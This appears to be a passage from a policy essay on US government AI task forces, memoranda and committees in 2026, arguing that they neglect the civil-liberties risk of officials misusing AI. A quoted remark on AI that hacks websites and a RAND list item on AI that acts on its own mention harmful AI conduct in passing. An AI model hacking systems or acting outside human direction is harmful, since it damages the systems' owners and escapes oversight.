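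Civil liberties are the part of the remit closest to a domestic cost, but they seem to have had little attention so far. At its first meeting, the force asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual uses, and "model control and accountability". It also set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and responsibility, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Civil liberties are not the named subject of any of these studies or committees. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

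"Model control and accountability" could include who may command a model. Clayton has so far talked about accountability as something companies owe the government. MeriTalk reports that he said of AI that hacks websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He did not discuss who would be responsible if the government told the AI to hack them.

Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump said the task force's purpose was "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests. Clayton described the task similarly in The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. Because its first job is to keep the lead, the task force is unlikely to conclude that the lead itself is a danger.

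Some members' agencies could also gain from the force's advice. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* reports that Clayton's appointment gives the intelligence agencies a prominent role in AI policy, and that they had already sought a larger part in evaluating advanced models. The agencies have expertise in hacking and espionage, so their wish for a larger part isn't evidence of bad faith. But nobody on the force has the job of arguing that the agencies should have less power. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the initiative had no lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

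The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. Its founding memorandum lists the threats as foreign states, international criminal groups, and individuals or companies that commit fraud or break other laws, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). An official who used AI illegally could fall into the last group. But the attorney general or people he chooses will lead the task force, and prosecutors may have to notify it before they open an AI case or bring charges. Requiring notice could make prosecutions more consistent, but it would also give a president's appointees early warning of a case against his allies.

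Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security comes closer to the subject. The White House promises to win a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" while "safeguarding the constitutional chain of command". Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech or carry out unlawful surveillance, and commanders are responsible for ensuring compliance. A standard closing clause prevents anyone from enforcing these promises in court. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), says the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

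The White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Biden memorandum that Trump's replaced, put more emphasis on rights and called for using AI in national security "while protecting human rights, civil rights, civil liberties, privacy, and safety". But both presidents treated the constitution as a limit on how agencies use AI. If they had weighed the danger to the constitution against the benefits of winning, they would also have had to ask whether to build the most powerful systems as fast as possible. The 2026 memorandum also called for a classified annex, so the public cannot know whether officials have asked that question in secret.

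In the annual defence law, Congress required the Pentagon to set up a committee by April 1, 2026 to think further ahead about advanced AI (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*). The members listed first are the deputy secretary of defense and the second-ranking officers of the armed services, who know a great deal about foreign threats but have little reason to study the danger from their own chain of command.

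Analysts outside government have also mostly left out the danger to a country's own political order. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND list sudden "wonder weapons", shifts in the balance of power, amateurs who could make weapons of mass destruction, AI that acts on its own, and instability on the path to AGI. They consider how AGI might change a society, but mainly because this could make a country stronger or weaker against its rivals. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which 30 countries backed, discusses concentration mainly in terms of a few companies dominating the AI market.
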